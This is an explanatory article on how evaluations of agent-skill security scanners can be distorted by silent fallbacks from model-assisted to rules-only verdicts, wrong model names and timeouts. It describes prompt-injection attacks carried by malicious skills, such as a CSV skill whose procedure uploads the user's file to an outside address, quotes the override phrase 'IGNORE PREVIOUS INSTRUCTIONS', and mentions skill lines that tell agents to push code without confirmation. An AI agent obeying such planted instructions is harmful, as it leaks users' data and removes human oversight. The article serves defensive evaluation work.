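# Recording scanner mode, model identity and timeouts in agent-security evaluations

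## What an agent-security scanner run is and how it can change without notice

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task and calls tools, such as a file reader or a shell, to carry it out. Many agents can load agent skills, which are folders of instructions, and often scripts, that the agent reads to perform a particular task. Public hubs distribute skills much as package registries distribute software, and attackers also use these hubs. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a February 2026 campaign that put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub, the hub for the OpenClaw agent.

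Hubs therefore run scanners, tools that inspect a skill, tool, file or prompt and return a security verdict. Papers also call them detectors. Some scanners apply only fixed rules, some leave the whole judgement to a language model, and some can work either way depending on a setting. Researchers compare scanners by running them over collections of labelled skills and publishing the scores, usually in a table that names each scanner and its model. A score reflects the named model only if that model took part in the verdicts. If a key is missing, a request is rejected or a time limit expires, the scanner may carry on without the model.

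### From folder to score

Yang and colleagues illustrate the threat with a skill that summarises CSV files. Its folder contains a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and a procedure. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. The last step of the procedure is to upload the user's CSV file to an outside address, supposedly to validate it. An agent that follows the procedure leaks the data, even if the folder contains no malicious code.

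Suppose an evaluator runs Cisco's open-source skill-scanner on this folder with the model switched on. The scanner applies its rules to the files: text patterns, an analysis of how data flows through shell and Python code, and checks for suspicious combinations across files. The data-flow analysis has little to analyze because the attack is an English sentence, and a text pattern matches only if someone wrote one for similar wording. The scanner also joins the skill's contents into a single prompt, omitting anything over its size limits, and asks the model for security findings, each with a threat category, a severity and an explanation.

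Suppose the model returns one finding, data exfiltration with severity HIGH. The scanner merges it with the rule findings and keeps the higher severity where two overlap. It blocks any skill with a finding rated HIGH or CRITICAL, so it blocks this one. The evaluator compares the verdict with the dataset's label, "malicious", and counts a correct detection.

If the same scan runs without the model and no rule matches the upload sentence, the merged list is empty, so the scanner passes the skill and the evaluator counts a miss. The scanner has still read every file, finished normally and returned a verdict. Rules often fail this way. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-scanner on rules alone, it missed 566 malicious skills, and they attributed 149 of those misses to attacks written as natural-language instructions.

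### Rules-only, assisted and live runs

The execution mode of a run describes whether rules, a model, or both produced the verdicts. In a rules-only run, the scanner calls no language model, and fixed patterns or code analysis determine the verdicts. Papers and manuals also call this static, offline or heuristic mode. In an assisted run, which papers often call static+LLM, rules and a model called during the run both contribute to the verdict. In a live run, every verdict comes from a model called during the run. For example, in Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, a model-driven agent gathers context, audits the code and reviews its own candidate findings, and a fixed formula then turns the remaining findings into a score.

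People use "assisted" and "live" loosely, so any report that uses either word for a result has to define it. For example, NVIDIA advertises "live vulnerability lookups" in its scanner SkillSpector. These lookups query OSV.dev, a public database of known software flaws, and don't require a language model. The feature has an automatic offline fallback, so even a rules-only run can depend on the state of the network. Yang and colleagues guarded against a related problem in skillscan-security, a rule-based community scanner, by switching off its automatic threat-intelligence updates.

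A bigger difference among "assisted" scanners is whether the model can remove findings. In skill-scanner, as Yang and colleagues configured it, the model can add findings or raise their severity but cannot remove what the rules found. SkillSpector adds a second model pass that reviews all findings, including those from the rules, and discards the ones it does not confirm. Without the model, skill-scanner can therefore only block less, while SkillSpector may also block benign skills that the review pass would have cleared. The documentation of Cisco AI Defense's *Skill Scanner* also lists an optional model-based "meta-analyzer" that filters out false alarms, so "skill-scanner, assisted" could describe a run with or without that filter.

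skill-scanner calls a model only if the user passes a flag and supplies an API key, whereas SkillSpector calls one unless the user passes a flag to stop it. Running both with default settings would therefore mean a rules-only run of the first and a model-assisted run of the second. For both tools, Yang and colleagues set the model and its network address through environment variables, outside the command, so someone who kept only the command line would know that they had asked for a model, but not which one.

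### How evaluators count verdicts

Scoring a scanner starts with counting its true positives (malicious skills it blocks), false negatives (malicious skills it lets through), false positives (benign skills it blocks) and true negatives (benign skills it lets through).

Suppose a scanner checks ten skills, four malicious and six benign, and blocks three of the malicious ones and two of the benign ones. That gives three true positives, one false negative, two false positives and four true negatives, which are enough to calculate the usual measures.

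| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | share of malicious skills that the scanner blocks | 3 / (3 + 1) | 0.75 |
| Precision | share of blocked skills that are malicious | 3 / (3 + 2) | 0.60 |
| False-positive rate | share of benign skills that the scanner blocks | 2 / (2 + 4) | 0.33 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) | 0.67 |

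F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it does not depend on true negatives. Benchmarks that attack an agent directly instead of testing a scanner mostly report the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their goal. A lower rate is better. All these measures are ratios of counts, and a verdict is counted the same way regardless of what produced it.

### Four substitutions

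A silent fallback occurs when a scanner switches to rules, another model or a default verdict and the reported result does not show the switch. A similar problem occurs when the scoring program treats a refusal as an answer, although nothing has switched. In all four cases, the results file can still have one row per skill, each with a verdict.

If a scanner uses both rules and a model, it can fall back on the rule findings when the model call fails, and the blocking rule still works on them. According to the release notes for NVIDIA's *SkillSpector v2.9.3* (2026), a malformed model response no longer stops the analysis; the scanner keeps its other findings, records the affected work as skipped and shows the results as degraded and incomplete. But an evaluation script that copies only the final recommendation into its table omits that warning, so the table doesn't show that the fallback occurred.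 The sample program in Cisco AI Defense's documentation prints the number of findings, the highest severity and, for an unsafe skill, a warning. It runs a code analyzer with no model, but the output would have the same form if a model had taken part.

A scanner can also switch to rules-only mode for single skills in a run that otherwise went as declared. As described above, skill-scanner leaves oversized content out of its prompt. Yang and colleagues examined 66 attacks that both the rules and the model had missed in assisted runs, and found that in 39 of them the instruction text had never reached the model. Only the rules were applied to that text, even if the results table labels the run as assisted. Execution mode can therefore vary between cases in the same run.

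The model that produces a response (the served model) can differ from the one named in the configuration (the requested model). This can happen because a provider points an old name at a new version, a gateway sends requests to another model when the first choice is busy, or an environment variable is still set from an earlier experiment. The results file still looks complete because a model did read each skill and return findings, but the model name will be wrong if the script copies it from the configuration. The error can matter a great deal, since AI-Infra-Guard scored an F1 of 0.16 with one model and 0.79 with another on the same set of skills collected from public hubs.

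Some programs have no way to record "no result", so they write "clean" or zero when the model doesn't answer. In the earlier example of ten skills, suppose the model call fails on three: a malicious skill that the scanner had blocked, a benign skill that it had wrongly blocked and a benign skill that it had passed. With "clean" as the default, recall would drop from 0.75 to 0.50. But precision would rise from 0.60 to 0.67 and the false-positive rate would halve to 0.17, so someone looking mainly at false alarms would mistake the outage for an improvement.

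In a test of an agent's resistance to attack, the same default can produce a perfect score. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) ran Agent Security Bench, a set of 400 attack cases, on two models whose chat templates rejected the format of the benchmark's messages. In four runs the server rejected all 400 requests, so none reached a model, but the benchmark reported an attack success rate of 0% each time. A partial failure is harder to spot. With one prompt-level defence, the template of a third model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases, and the benchmark reported a rate of 30.0%, close to the 30.5% for the undefended agent. On the 320 cases that reached the model in all the runs compared, the defence had raised the rate from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov propose a third verdict, "inconclusive", for such cases.

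A scanner's default can also be strict. For example, skill-scanner has a rule that treats insufficient analysis coverage as a high-severity finding, which is enough to block the skill. That may be prudent for a hub deciding what to publish, but in a benchmark it means that malicious skills the scanner could not properly inspect count as detections, and benign ones count as false alarms.

When a model refuses to assess a skill, the scanner may still record a verdict. For example, a model given a credential-stealing skill to inspect may decline to discuss it. The reply arrives on time and the API reports success, so an error counter stays at zero. A parser that looks for findings finds none and returns "clean", while a cruder one that searches for words like "malicious" may flag the skill as malicious.

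The closest measured case in this literature is agents failing to act, which is not quite the same as refusing. When Bounite and Iklassov wrapped a warning around the task given to Mistral-Nemo-12B, 110 attacks that had worked before stopped working. In 76 of them the defended agent made no tool call and answered each step with a written plan, and the benchmark counted all 76 as thwarted attacks. They accept that count because the agent was running and the attack did fail, but they also report the share of cases in which the agent called any tool, so that readers can tell a safer agent from an idle one. An extra figure is not enough when a scanner's model refuses, because the scanner's job is to return a judgement.

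### Repeating a run and knowing what caused its result

Rerunning a scan to check a doubtful result may not reveal a fallback, because a fallback can produce the same results every time. A scanner whose API key is missing will return the same rule-based verdicts tomorrow, and a server that rejects every request because of a formatting mismatch will keep rejecting them. Agreement between two runs shows that the same causes were at work in both, but not which causes they were.

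Bounite and Iklassov write, "Reproducible is not the same as attributable", and give an example in which no component failed. They ran Llama-3.1-8B twice on the 400 cases with the same agent, attacks and server, and changed only the Python interpreter's hash seed, which affects the order in which Python lists the members of a set. Fifty-nine verdicts differed between the two runs. The benchmark passed the names of the agent's tools through a set, so the seed determined whether the attacker's tool came first or last in the list given to the model. Repeating each run with its own seed produced the same 400 verdicts.

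Summary scores can hide changes of this kind, so a stable F1 score is weak evidence that nothing changed. Yang and colleagues ran skill-scanner three times in assisted mode on one set of skills, using the same model, Qwen3.6. The F1 scores had a standard deviation of only 0.010, but 16.3% of the skills did not get the same verdict in all three runs.

How well an evaluator can keep the model unchanged depends on where it runs. Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own machines can keep the same weights, serving software and settings. Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of attacks on language-model prompts, that fixed seeds and decoding settings then support exact replay if the hardware and software versions stay constant. That condition is hard to meet. On another benchmark, Bounite and Iklassov found that two server instances started with identical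 flags disagreed on as many as 116 of 397 verdicts.

When a model is behind a provider's API, the provider holds the weights and runs the serving software. It can change either, or add a filter in front of them, without changing the model's name. It can also withdraw the model. An evaluator can record which model they requested, which one the API reported and when the call took place, but cannot keep a copy of the model to run later. Hong and colleagues therefore treat results from hosted models as "timestamp-anchored measurements" rather than permanent properties of a model. Their platform logs the prompts, responses, component settings, query counts, running time and timestamps for each configured experiment.

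A hosted model may give different results for the same test even on the same day. When Bounite and Iklassov reran identical tests through production APIs, 13.8% of the verdicts changed for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon, and they could not separate the effect of the hash seed from this background variation. A few changed verdicts between an API run in March and another in June therefore do not show that the provider replaced the model. The provider could also have replaced it without the score changing.

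## How much the score depends on whether a model ran

A scanner's score can change far more when the model doesn't run at all than when the provider updates it without notice. An evaluator can measure the effect by running the scanner over the same skills twice, with the model and without it. Yang and colleagues did this for skill-scanner and SkillSpector, and published enough counts to calculate how a partial fallback would change the score.

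### Two scanners in both modes

The test collection contains 886 malicious and 591 benign skills from seven datasets. (Yang and colleagues give a total of 1,147 in their abstract, but their dataset table and all sixteen rows of results add up to 1,477.) Two datasets hold "wild" skills, which other researchers had collected from public registries. The other five are synthetic, with attacks that the datasets' creators wrote. The labels on the wild skills followed no common standard, so the team reread the skills and kept as malicious only those written to compromise the user. They left out skills whose intent was unclear and well-meant skills that could still do harm. Of the 157 skills labelled malicious in the MalWild dataset, they kept 95.

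Besides skill-scanner and SkillSpector, they tested four scanners that have only one mode. skillscan-security and ClawHub's own moderation engine, which the team calls ClawHub-Mod, use only rules. AI-Infra-Guard and skill-vetter always need a model; skill-vetter is itself a skill, which takes a coding agent through an audit. Every configuration that needs a model ran once with each of three: Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on the team's own machines, and GPT-5.4 through a commercial API. These are the results for the two scanners that have both modes:

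| Scanner | Model | Malicious blocked | Benign blocked | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | none | 320 | 71 | 0.361 | 0.120 | 0.818 | 0.501 |
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 843 | 105 | 0.951 | 0.178 | 0.889 | 0.919 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 834 | 104 | 0.941 | 0.176 | 0.889 | 0.914 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 781 | 98 | 0.881 | 0.166 | 0.889 | 0.885 |
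| SkillSpector | none | 461 | 102 | 0.520 | 0.173 | 0.819 | 0.636 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 608 | 41 | 0.687 | 0.070 | 0.937 | 0.793 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 759 | 61 | 0.858 | 0.103 | 0.926 | 0.890 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 835 | 131 | 0.942 | 0.222 | 0.864 | 0.902 |

For skill-scanner, having a model matters much more than which model it is. Any of the three models raises F1 by at least 0.38, and the best and worst differ by only 0.034. The choice matters more for SkillSpector, where a model adds between 0.16 and 0.27 to F1 and the best and worst differ by 0.11. A wrong model name in a SkillSpector result can therefore mislead a reader almost as badly as a missing model.

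No model is best for every scanner. SkillSpector has its highest F1 with GPT-5.4, while skill-scanner and skill-vetter have their lowest. With GPT-5.4, skill-vetter blocks 31% of benign skills, compared with 6% with Qwen3.6 and 7% with DeepSeek-V4. The pooled scores also hide large differences on single datasets. For example, skill-scanner's F1 on MalWild is 0.50 with GPT-5.4 and 0.89 with either of the other two models.

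A reader can't tell from a score alone whether a model ran. Across all six scanners, F1 ranges from 0.139 to 0.771 with rules only and from 0.793 to 0.943 with a model, a gap of just 0.022 between the two ranges. skillscan-security reaches 0.771 with rules only by blocking 85% of the malicious skills, but it also blocks half of the benign ones.

### How merging sets the direction of the error

If someone labels a rules-only result as a model-assisted one, the direction of the error depends on what the scanner lets its model do.

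In the configuration that Yang and colleagues ran, skill-scanner's model cannot delete findings, so every skill that the rules block stays blocked when the model is added. Adding the model therefore cannot lower recall or the false-positive rate, and both rose with all three models. Precision also rose. With Qwen3.6, the scanner blocked 557 more skills than with rules alone, and 523 of those were malicious, a higher proportion than among the skills the rules blocked.

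A rules-only result reported under a model's name will thus understate both how much skill-scanner detects and how many false alarms it raises. Adding the optional meta-analyzer could shift the results either way, but the commands the team lists for its own runs don't include it.

SkillSpector lets the model remove findings as well. Three model-based analyzers look for particular kinds of problem in each file, and the review pass then keeps only the findings it confirms with at least 0.6 confidence. The scanner adds up the severity scores of the remaining findings, multiplies the sum by a coefficient if the skill contains executable scripts, and blocks the skill if the total reaches a threshold.

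Using a model can lower or raise the number of benign skills SkillSpector blocks, depending on whether the model clears more false alarms than it adds. The number fell from 102 without a model to 41 with Qwen3.6 and 61 with DeepSeek-V4, but rose to 131 with GPT-5.4. If SkillSpector silently fell back to scanning without a model, it would therefore look too strict in a result labelled Qwen3.6 and too lenient in one labelled GPT-5.4.

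The review pass also throws out correct findings. Across the three models, Yang and colleagues counted 109 cases in which SkillSpector's rules blocked a malicious skill but the assisted run let it through, most of them with Qwen3.6. In those cases, a fallback to the rules would have produced the right verdict.

### The effect of attack type

The loss from a missing model depends on how the attacks in a benchmark are written. The share of malicious skills that each scanner blocked, on rules alone and with Qwen3.6, varies widely across four of the datasets:

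| Dataset | skill-scanner, rules | skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 | SkillSpector, rules | SkillSpector, Qwen3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASB | 7.5% | 96.8% | 11.8% | 64.5% |
| Skill-Inject | 0% | 85.0% | 15.0% | 65.0% |
| SkillTrustBench | 74.7% | 96.0% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| MalWild | 3.2% | 91.6% | 95.8% | 48.4% |

OASB's attacks are written in ordinary language rather than code, which Yang and colleagues say is why rules do so badly on it. On SkillTrustBench, the rules alone find three-quarters or more of the malicious skills. An evaluator who used only SkillTrustBench could therefore get a respectable F1 of 0.77 for skill-scanner even if the model never ran. On OASB, the same failure would give an F1 of 0.14, low enough that few people would publish it without checking.

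MalWild is an exception to the general pattern. SkillSpector's rules block 91 of its 95 malicious skills, while the assisted run with Qwen3.6 blocks only 46. The review pass is the most likely reason. The rules-only F1 of 0.958 is the highest of all sixteen configurations on this dataset, so a run that fell back to the rules would have looked like an excellent result for whichever model the results table named. MalWild is small, however, and unusual in that all 34 of its benign skills were labelled malicious until the team reclassified them.

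### When some cases fall back

An evaluator may notice a run in which every model call fails. More often, a server is overloaded for an hour, or a rate limit cuts off the last part of a batch, and only some of the cases fall back.

Suppose that a share q of the cases falls back and that chance alone decides which ones. Each count in the result is then, on average, a weighted mix of the two modes:

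expected count = (1 − q) × count with the model + q × count on rules alone

Take skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 and a fallback of 20%. The expected number of true positives is 0.8 × 843 + 0.2 × 320, or about 738, and the expected number of false positives is 0.8 × 105 + 0.2 × 71, or about 98. Recall is 738 / 886, or 0.83. Precision is 738 / (738 + 98), or 0.88, and F1 comes to 0.86. The same calculation for other values of q gives:

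| Share of cases that fall back | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.951 | 0.178 | 0.919 |
| 5% | 0.922 | 0.175 | 0.905 |
| 10% | 0.892 | 0.172 | 0.889 |
| 20% | 0.833 | 0.166 | 0.857 |
| 50% | 0.656 | 0.149 | 0.748 |
| 100% | 0.361 | 0.120 | 0.501 |

Each row down to 20% looks like the result of a slightly weaker model rather than a failure, with a slightly lower false-positive rate.

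Even a small share of fallback cases can change a ranking. In the intact results, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 has a higher F1 (0.919) than SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 (0.902). If about 6% of skill-scanner's cases fall back (some 88 of 1,477 skills), its expected F1 drops below SkillSpector's. The lead was already uncertain because it rests on one run of each configuration. When Yang and colleagues ran SkillSpector with Qwen3.6 three times, the standard deviation of F1 was between 0.008 and 0.032, depending on the dataset. The gap of 0.018 is about that size, so nobody would notice a 6% fallback from the score alone.

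For SkillSpector, a 20% fallback would move the false-positive rate from 7.0% to about 9.0% with Qwen3.6, and from 22.2% to about 21.2% with GPT-5.4. But the formula fits this scanner less well, because it assumes that a case which falls back gets the verdict of a rules-only run. SkillSpector makes several model calls per skill, and some may succeed while others fail. If the three analyzers fail and the review pass works, the model can clear rule findings without adding any of its own. The scanner then blocks no more skills than the rules alone would, and probably fewer. Recall in such a run is lower than in either of the modes that the formula mixes.

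### Failures do not strike at random

The formula also assumes that every skill is equally likely to fall back, but long and complex skills are more likely to exceed a prompt limit or run out of time. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) built a scanner that also rewrites the vulnerable skills it finds. When they reviewed a sample of its confirmed findings in popular skills, nine had no complete patch to assess. Eight of these came from two skills that were 17 to 19 times the median size.

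The content of a skill also matters. The same team tested several models on 165 skills with planted attacks. They had to drop Claude Fable 5 because its cybersecurity safeguards aborted every run. Their scanner has no rules to fall back on, so the failure was obvious. A scanner with both rules and a model might have continued and reported rules-only verdicts for every skill under the name Claude Fable 5. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, 26 of the 165 scans failed, mostly because the model returned an empty or unusable response. A fallback rate that high, about 16%, would spoil most comparisons between scanners.

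If models tend to refuse malicious skills more than benign ones, fewer failures are needed to lower F1 by the same amount. For example, if 20% of the malicious skills and none of the benign ones fall back to skill-scanner's rules, only 12% of all cases have fallen back, but F1 drops to about 0.85, much as it did when a random 20% of all cases fell back.

For skill-scanner, it is possible to calculate how much non-random fallbacks could change the score. Because the model never deletes a finding, the 320 malicious skills that the rules block should all be among the 843 that the assisted run blocks. That leaves 523 malicious and 34 benign skills that the scanner blocks only when Qwen3.6 takes part. A fallback on any other skill changes nothing. Suppose 20% of the collection, or 295 skills, falls back. In the worst case, all 295 are among the 523, and F1 drops to 0.71. In the best case, they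 include all 34 of the model's false alarms and none of the 523, and F1 rises to 0.94, above the score of the intact run. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows that an evaluator who knows the share of failed calls can tell little about their effect on the score without also knowing which cases failed.

A more realistic case is a batch that runs one dataset at a time. Suppose the server goes down while skill-scanner works through the 161 skills from OASB. At the rates for that dataset, the scanner loses 83 detections and its overall F1 drops from 0.919 to 0.868. If 161 skills chosen at random fell back instead, it would lose 57. If the outage hits SkillTrustBench, 300 skills fall back, but the scanner loses only 32 detections and its F1 is still 0.905.

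### When every case falls back

With skill-scanner, Qwen3.6 and GPT-5.4 differ by 7 percentage points in recall, and either model lets the scanner block more than twice as many malicious skills as its rules alone. If a fault in the shared setup stopped all model calls, an evaluator comparing the two models would get the same rule-based verdicts from both runs, with an F1 of 0.501 each time. The evaluator could then reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the scanner is poor and that the choice of model makes no difference to it.

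A partial fallback has the same effect, but weaker. If the same random share q falls back in both runs, the expected difference in recall shrinks by the factor 1 − q, so a 50% fallback would reduce the 7-point difference to 3.5 points. If only the Qwen3.6 run is affected, a fallback of about 11% eliminates its lead over GPT-5.4 in F1.

An evaluator should be suspicious if two models give identical verdicts on every skill. When Yang and colleagues ran skill-scanner three times with the same model, the verdict varied for about 70 of the 1,477 skills. Two different models are unlikely to agree more closely than repeated runs of the same model.

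### Comparisons on other benchmarks

Mecca and colleagues ran the same two scanners without a model and with Claude Sonnet 5. They tested 180 skills into which their own red-team agent had written attacks, and 165 skills from Skill-Inject. Every skill contains a known attack, so these sets can't be used to measure false positives. The team counted how often a scanner reported anything about a skill, and how often one of its findings pointed to the planted attack. For the second count, GPT-5.6 Sol compared the findings with the planted text, and a range in the results means that some matches were only plausible. Reviewers manually checked 64 cases and agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol on 52. Only two of the 12 disagreements concerned skill-scanner, and none concerned SkillSpector.

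| Scanner | Model | Generated set: any finding | Generated set: attack found | Skill-Inject: any finding | Skill-Inject: attack found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | none | 7.2% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| skill-scanner | Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.6% | 93.9% | 100% | 78.8–79.4% |
| SkillSpector | none | 40.6% | 25.0–26.1% | 80.0% | 29.7–31.5% |
| SkillSpector | Claude Sonnet 5 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

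Without a model, skill-scanner reported a finding for only one of the 165 Skill-Inject skills, because that attack contained the literal words "IGNORE PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS". This is consistent with the study by Yang and colleagues, in which skill-scanner's rules blocked none of the 100 malicious skills from the same benchmark.

SkillSpector's results on Skill-Inject show how a loose criterion for detection can hide a fallback to rules alone. The looser the criterion, the smaller the apparent difference between running with and without the model. The scanner reported something in 80.0% of the skills without the model and 98.8% with it, so a reader could mistake the 80% for a passable result from a cheaper model. But the rules identified the attack in only about 30% of the skills, and in most of the rest they flagged something unrelated. Yang and colleagues applied a stricter test, whether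 the scanner blocked the skill, and found that the rules caught 15% of their sample.

Removing the model reduced the share of skills with any finding more than changing the model did here. That share fell by 7 to 20 percentage points for the scanners that use a model when DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced Claude Sonnet 5, but by at least 88 points for skill-scanner when it ran without a model.

Adding a model does not always help that much. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) looked for lines in skills that reduce human control over an agent, such as an instruction to push code without confirmation. Most of these lines are there for convenience, not as attacks, so they are borderline targets for the scanners. Of 400 hand-labelled pieces of text, 61 contained such an instruction. skill-scanner found one of them with its rules alone and nine with GPT-5.4 added. SkillSpector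 found 13 without a model and 28 with one.

With rules alone, skill-scanner had an F1 of 0.03 and SkillSpector 0.21. With GPT-5.4, they reached 0.21 and 0.34. Sanko and Tian also tested a baseline with no model, a list of 36 phrase patterns, which had an F1 of 0.33. So the better of the two scanners, even with a frontier model, did about as well as a keyword search. The comparison somewhat favors the keyword list, because the researchers had used the same patterns to collect the text. When they gave GPT-5.4 their own definitions and asked it directly about oversight, its F1 was 0.65. The same model scored 0.21, 0.34 or 0.65 depending on the program around it and the question in the prompt, so even a correct model name is only a partial description of what a run measured.

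### Rules-only runs as declared baselines

A rules-only result is acceptable if it is labelled as one. ramimac.me's *Claude Code Skills Scanner Benchmark* compares eight scanners and states in its limitations that all of them ran offline, including some that could have used a model. Cisco's scanner missed all three known malicious skills in the test, and ramimac.me suggests that it probably needs a model to recognise social engineering. Because the benchmark discloses how the scanners ran, readers can tell that this result applies to the scanner's rules and not to everything the product can do. Three skills are also too few to rank the scanners.

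Researchers in other fields also keep the two modes apart. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which AI companies, funders and regulators react to benchmark scores. Either fixed heuristics or a language model can make the decisions. The team bases its statistical claims on many heuristic runs and uses a smaller number of model-driven runs mainly to examine why the simulated organisations acted as they did.

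In a scanner evaluation, a rules-only run is best used as a control alongside the assisted run. Comparing the two shows how many detections depend on the model. For skill-scanner with Qwen3.6, that is 523 of 843 (62%) over the whole collection, but only about 32 of 144 on SkillTrustBench. The evaluator then also knows in advance how far a fallback to rules alone could lower the score on each dataset, and where the drop would be hard to notice. The control is cheap because it uses no tokens, and one run is enough if the rules are deterministic and there are no live lookups.

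The two runs have to use the same skills, scanner version, blocking rule and settings, apart from the model. A baseline taken from another paper will rarely meet those conditions. Yang and colleagues tested skill-scanner 2.0.11 and SkillSpector 2.1.5, while Sanko and Tian used versions 2.2.1 and 2.12.0, and the rules may have changed between versions.

SkillSpector blocked 147 more malicious skills with Qwen3.6 than with rules alone. That difference is the number of skills the model caught that the rules had missed, minus the number it cleared by mistake. On MalWild, SkillSpector blocked 45 fewer with the model. To measure the two effects separately in a scanner like this, an evaluator has to keep the verdict on every skill from both runs and compare them one by one.

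## Fixing the execution mode and catching a fallback to rules

Comparing an assisted run with a rules-only control makes sense only if each ran in the mode on its label. Setting the mode with a command-line flag does not guarantee that the scanner runs in it. The model can contribute to a verdict only if the scanner has a valid key, the provider accepts the request, the whole skill fits in the prompt and the scanner can read the reply. If any of these conditions is not met, the scanner may fall back to its rules.

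### How a failed call becomes a rules verdict

The scanner usually reads its API key from an environment variable. The key may be missing because the evaluator moved the job to a new container or misspelled the variable's name. In Cisco's *GitHub Actions* guide, the model's key is an optional secret that a workflow needs only when the user turns the model on. GitHub normally withholds secrets from workflows triggered by pull requests from forks, so the same workflow can have a key on one run and none on the next. If the scanner skips the model step when it finds no key, it sends no request to the model.

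A key can also belong to the wrong provider. According to the July 2026 README of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, the scanner calls NVIDIA's hosted service unless the user chooses another provider. A user who sets an Anthropic key but forgets to change the provider has therefore given the scanner no key for the service it will call. A mistyped or retired model name fails later, when the provider rejects the request.

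The provider may also reject requests because the key has expired, the account has no credit or too many requests arrived at once. An expired key affects every case, an empty balance affects every case after the credit runs out, and a rate limit affects scattered cases, mostly when many scans run in parallel. Some providers return the same status code, 429, for an empty balance and a rate limit. A program that waits and retries after a 429 can then use up all its retries on an empty balance, which waiting will not fix.

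The provider may reject a request if the skill is too long for the prompt, but if the scanner trims the skill first, as skill-scanner does, the call succeeds without an error.

Replies have a length limit too, often called `max_tokens`. When a model reaches it, the provider returns the unfinished text with a success status and, usually, a field giving the reason it stopped. *When your LLM pipeline silently returns zero* (2026) describes a case in Loud Camel, a tool that helps academics promote their research. One of its daily scans scored a couple of dozen items but delivered no results because the model had hit its output limit. The parser still returned a valid Python dictionary, every type check passed and nothing appeared in the log. This is one developer's account of one incident, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

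A step that repairs broken JSON can have the same effect in a security scanner. If the reply stops in the middle of its first finding, the repair step may discard the unfinished finding and close the list, leaving a well-formed reply with no findings. Parsing can also fail on a complete reply, for example if the model wrote a sentence before the JSON or used a severity level that the program does not support.

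Whether any of these failures reaches the evaluator depends on a few lines of code. This scanner hides them:

```python
def scan(skill):
    findings = run_rules(skill)
    try:
        reply = call_model(trim(skill))
        findings += parse(reply)
    except Exception:
        pass
    return "block" if has_high(findings) else "pass"
```

The `except` line catches every error from the model call and from the parser, and `pass` discards it. The function then applies the blocking rule to whatever the rules found. A programmer may have written it this way for a good reason, since a hub would rather have a rules verdict than a crashed scan. An evaluator needs a scanner that withholds the verdict and reports the error:

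```python
def scan(skill):
    findings = run_rules(skill)
    try:
        if too_long(skill):
            raise ModelFailure("skill exceeds prompt limit")
        reply = call_model(skill)
        if reply.stop_reason == "length":
            raise ModelFailure("reply cut off")
        model_findings = parse_strictly(reply)
    except Exception as error:
        return {"verdict": None, "error": str(error),
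                "rule_findings": findings}
    blocked = has_high(findings + model_findings)
    return {"verdict": "block" if blocked else "pass", "error": None}
```

The reporting version has to test for trimmed prompts and cut-off replies because neither raises an exception, so removing `pass` from the hiding version would not have caught them. Its strict parser also rejects a reply that has no list of findings, so only an explicit empty list counts as "nothing found". It keeps the rule findings in a separate field, where a hub can still use them.

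### What Cisco and NVIDIA document

These are the documented settings for choosing the mode in skill-scanner and SkillSpector:

| | skill-scanner | SkillSpector |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scan | rules only | rules and model |
| Rules-only run | leave out `--use-llm`, `--enable-meta` and `--use-aidefense` | `--no-llm` |
| Assisted run | `--use-llm` and an API key | default, with credentials for the provider |
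| Choice of model | `SKILL_SCANNER_LLM_MODEL` | `SKILLSPECTOR_PROVIDER` and `SKILLSPECTOR_MODEL` |
| Control from Python | list of analyzers | `use_llm` set to true or false |

The `--use-aidefense` flag sends text to a cloud service that Cisco AI Defense describes as AI-based, so a run with that flag is not rules-only, even without `--use-llm`.

In its overview of skill-scanner, Cisco AI Defense lists an API key as a requirement for the model-based analyzer but does not describe what happens if the key is missing or a call fails. An evaluator has to test this in the version being used. Exit codes don't show whether the model-based analyzer ran. With the documented option `--fail-on-severity`, the scanner exits with an error when it has serious findings, so a normal exit means only that it had none.

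A scanner's default scan can change between versions, so "rules-only" can refer to different sets of rules. According to Cisco's *Security scanner for Agent Skills packages*, the package page for version 1.0.2, a scan without flags runs only the static analyzer. According to the current documentation, it also checks Python bytecode and shell pipelines.

NVIDIA documents more about failure, and the behavior has changed several times. In June 2026, *fix* (sergio-sisternes-epam, 2026) reported a crash in APM, a Microsoft tool that can run SkillSpector as an external scanner. When a user had no API key, SkillSpector printed an error message instead of a report in SARIF, a standard JSON format for code analysis results, and APM crashed when it tried to parse the message. The fix showed the user the first line of the message and added `--no-llm` to the default command.

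That made the scans work, but it also means that anyone who tests SkillSpector through APM with this default measures only the rules. An evaluator who calls a scanner through another tool should therefore check the exact command that tool runs.

The May 2026 README of NVIDIA's *SkillSpector* does not mention them, but the README from a month later lists three fields in the JSON report that record whether the model was requested and available. `llm_requested` is false after a scan with `--no-llm`. `llm_available` is true in the example of a full scan. `llm_error` appears only if the user requested the model and it was unavailable. SkillSpector can therefore finish a report without the requested model, but the report then contains `llm_error`. Evaluators with an older copy should check that their version writes these fields.

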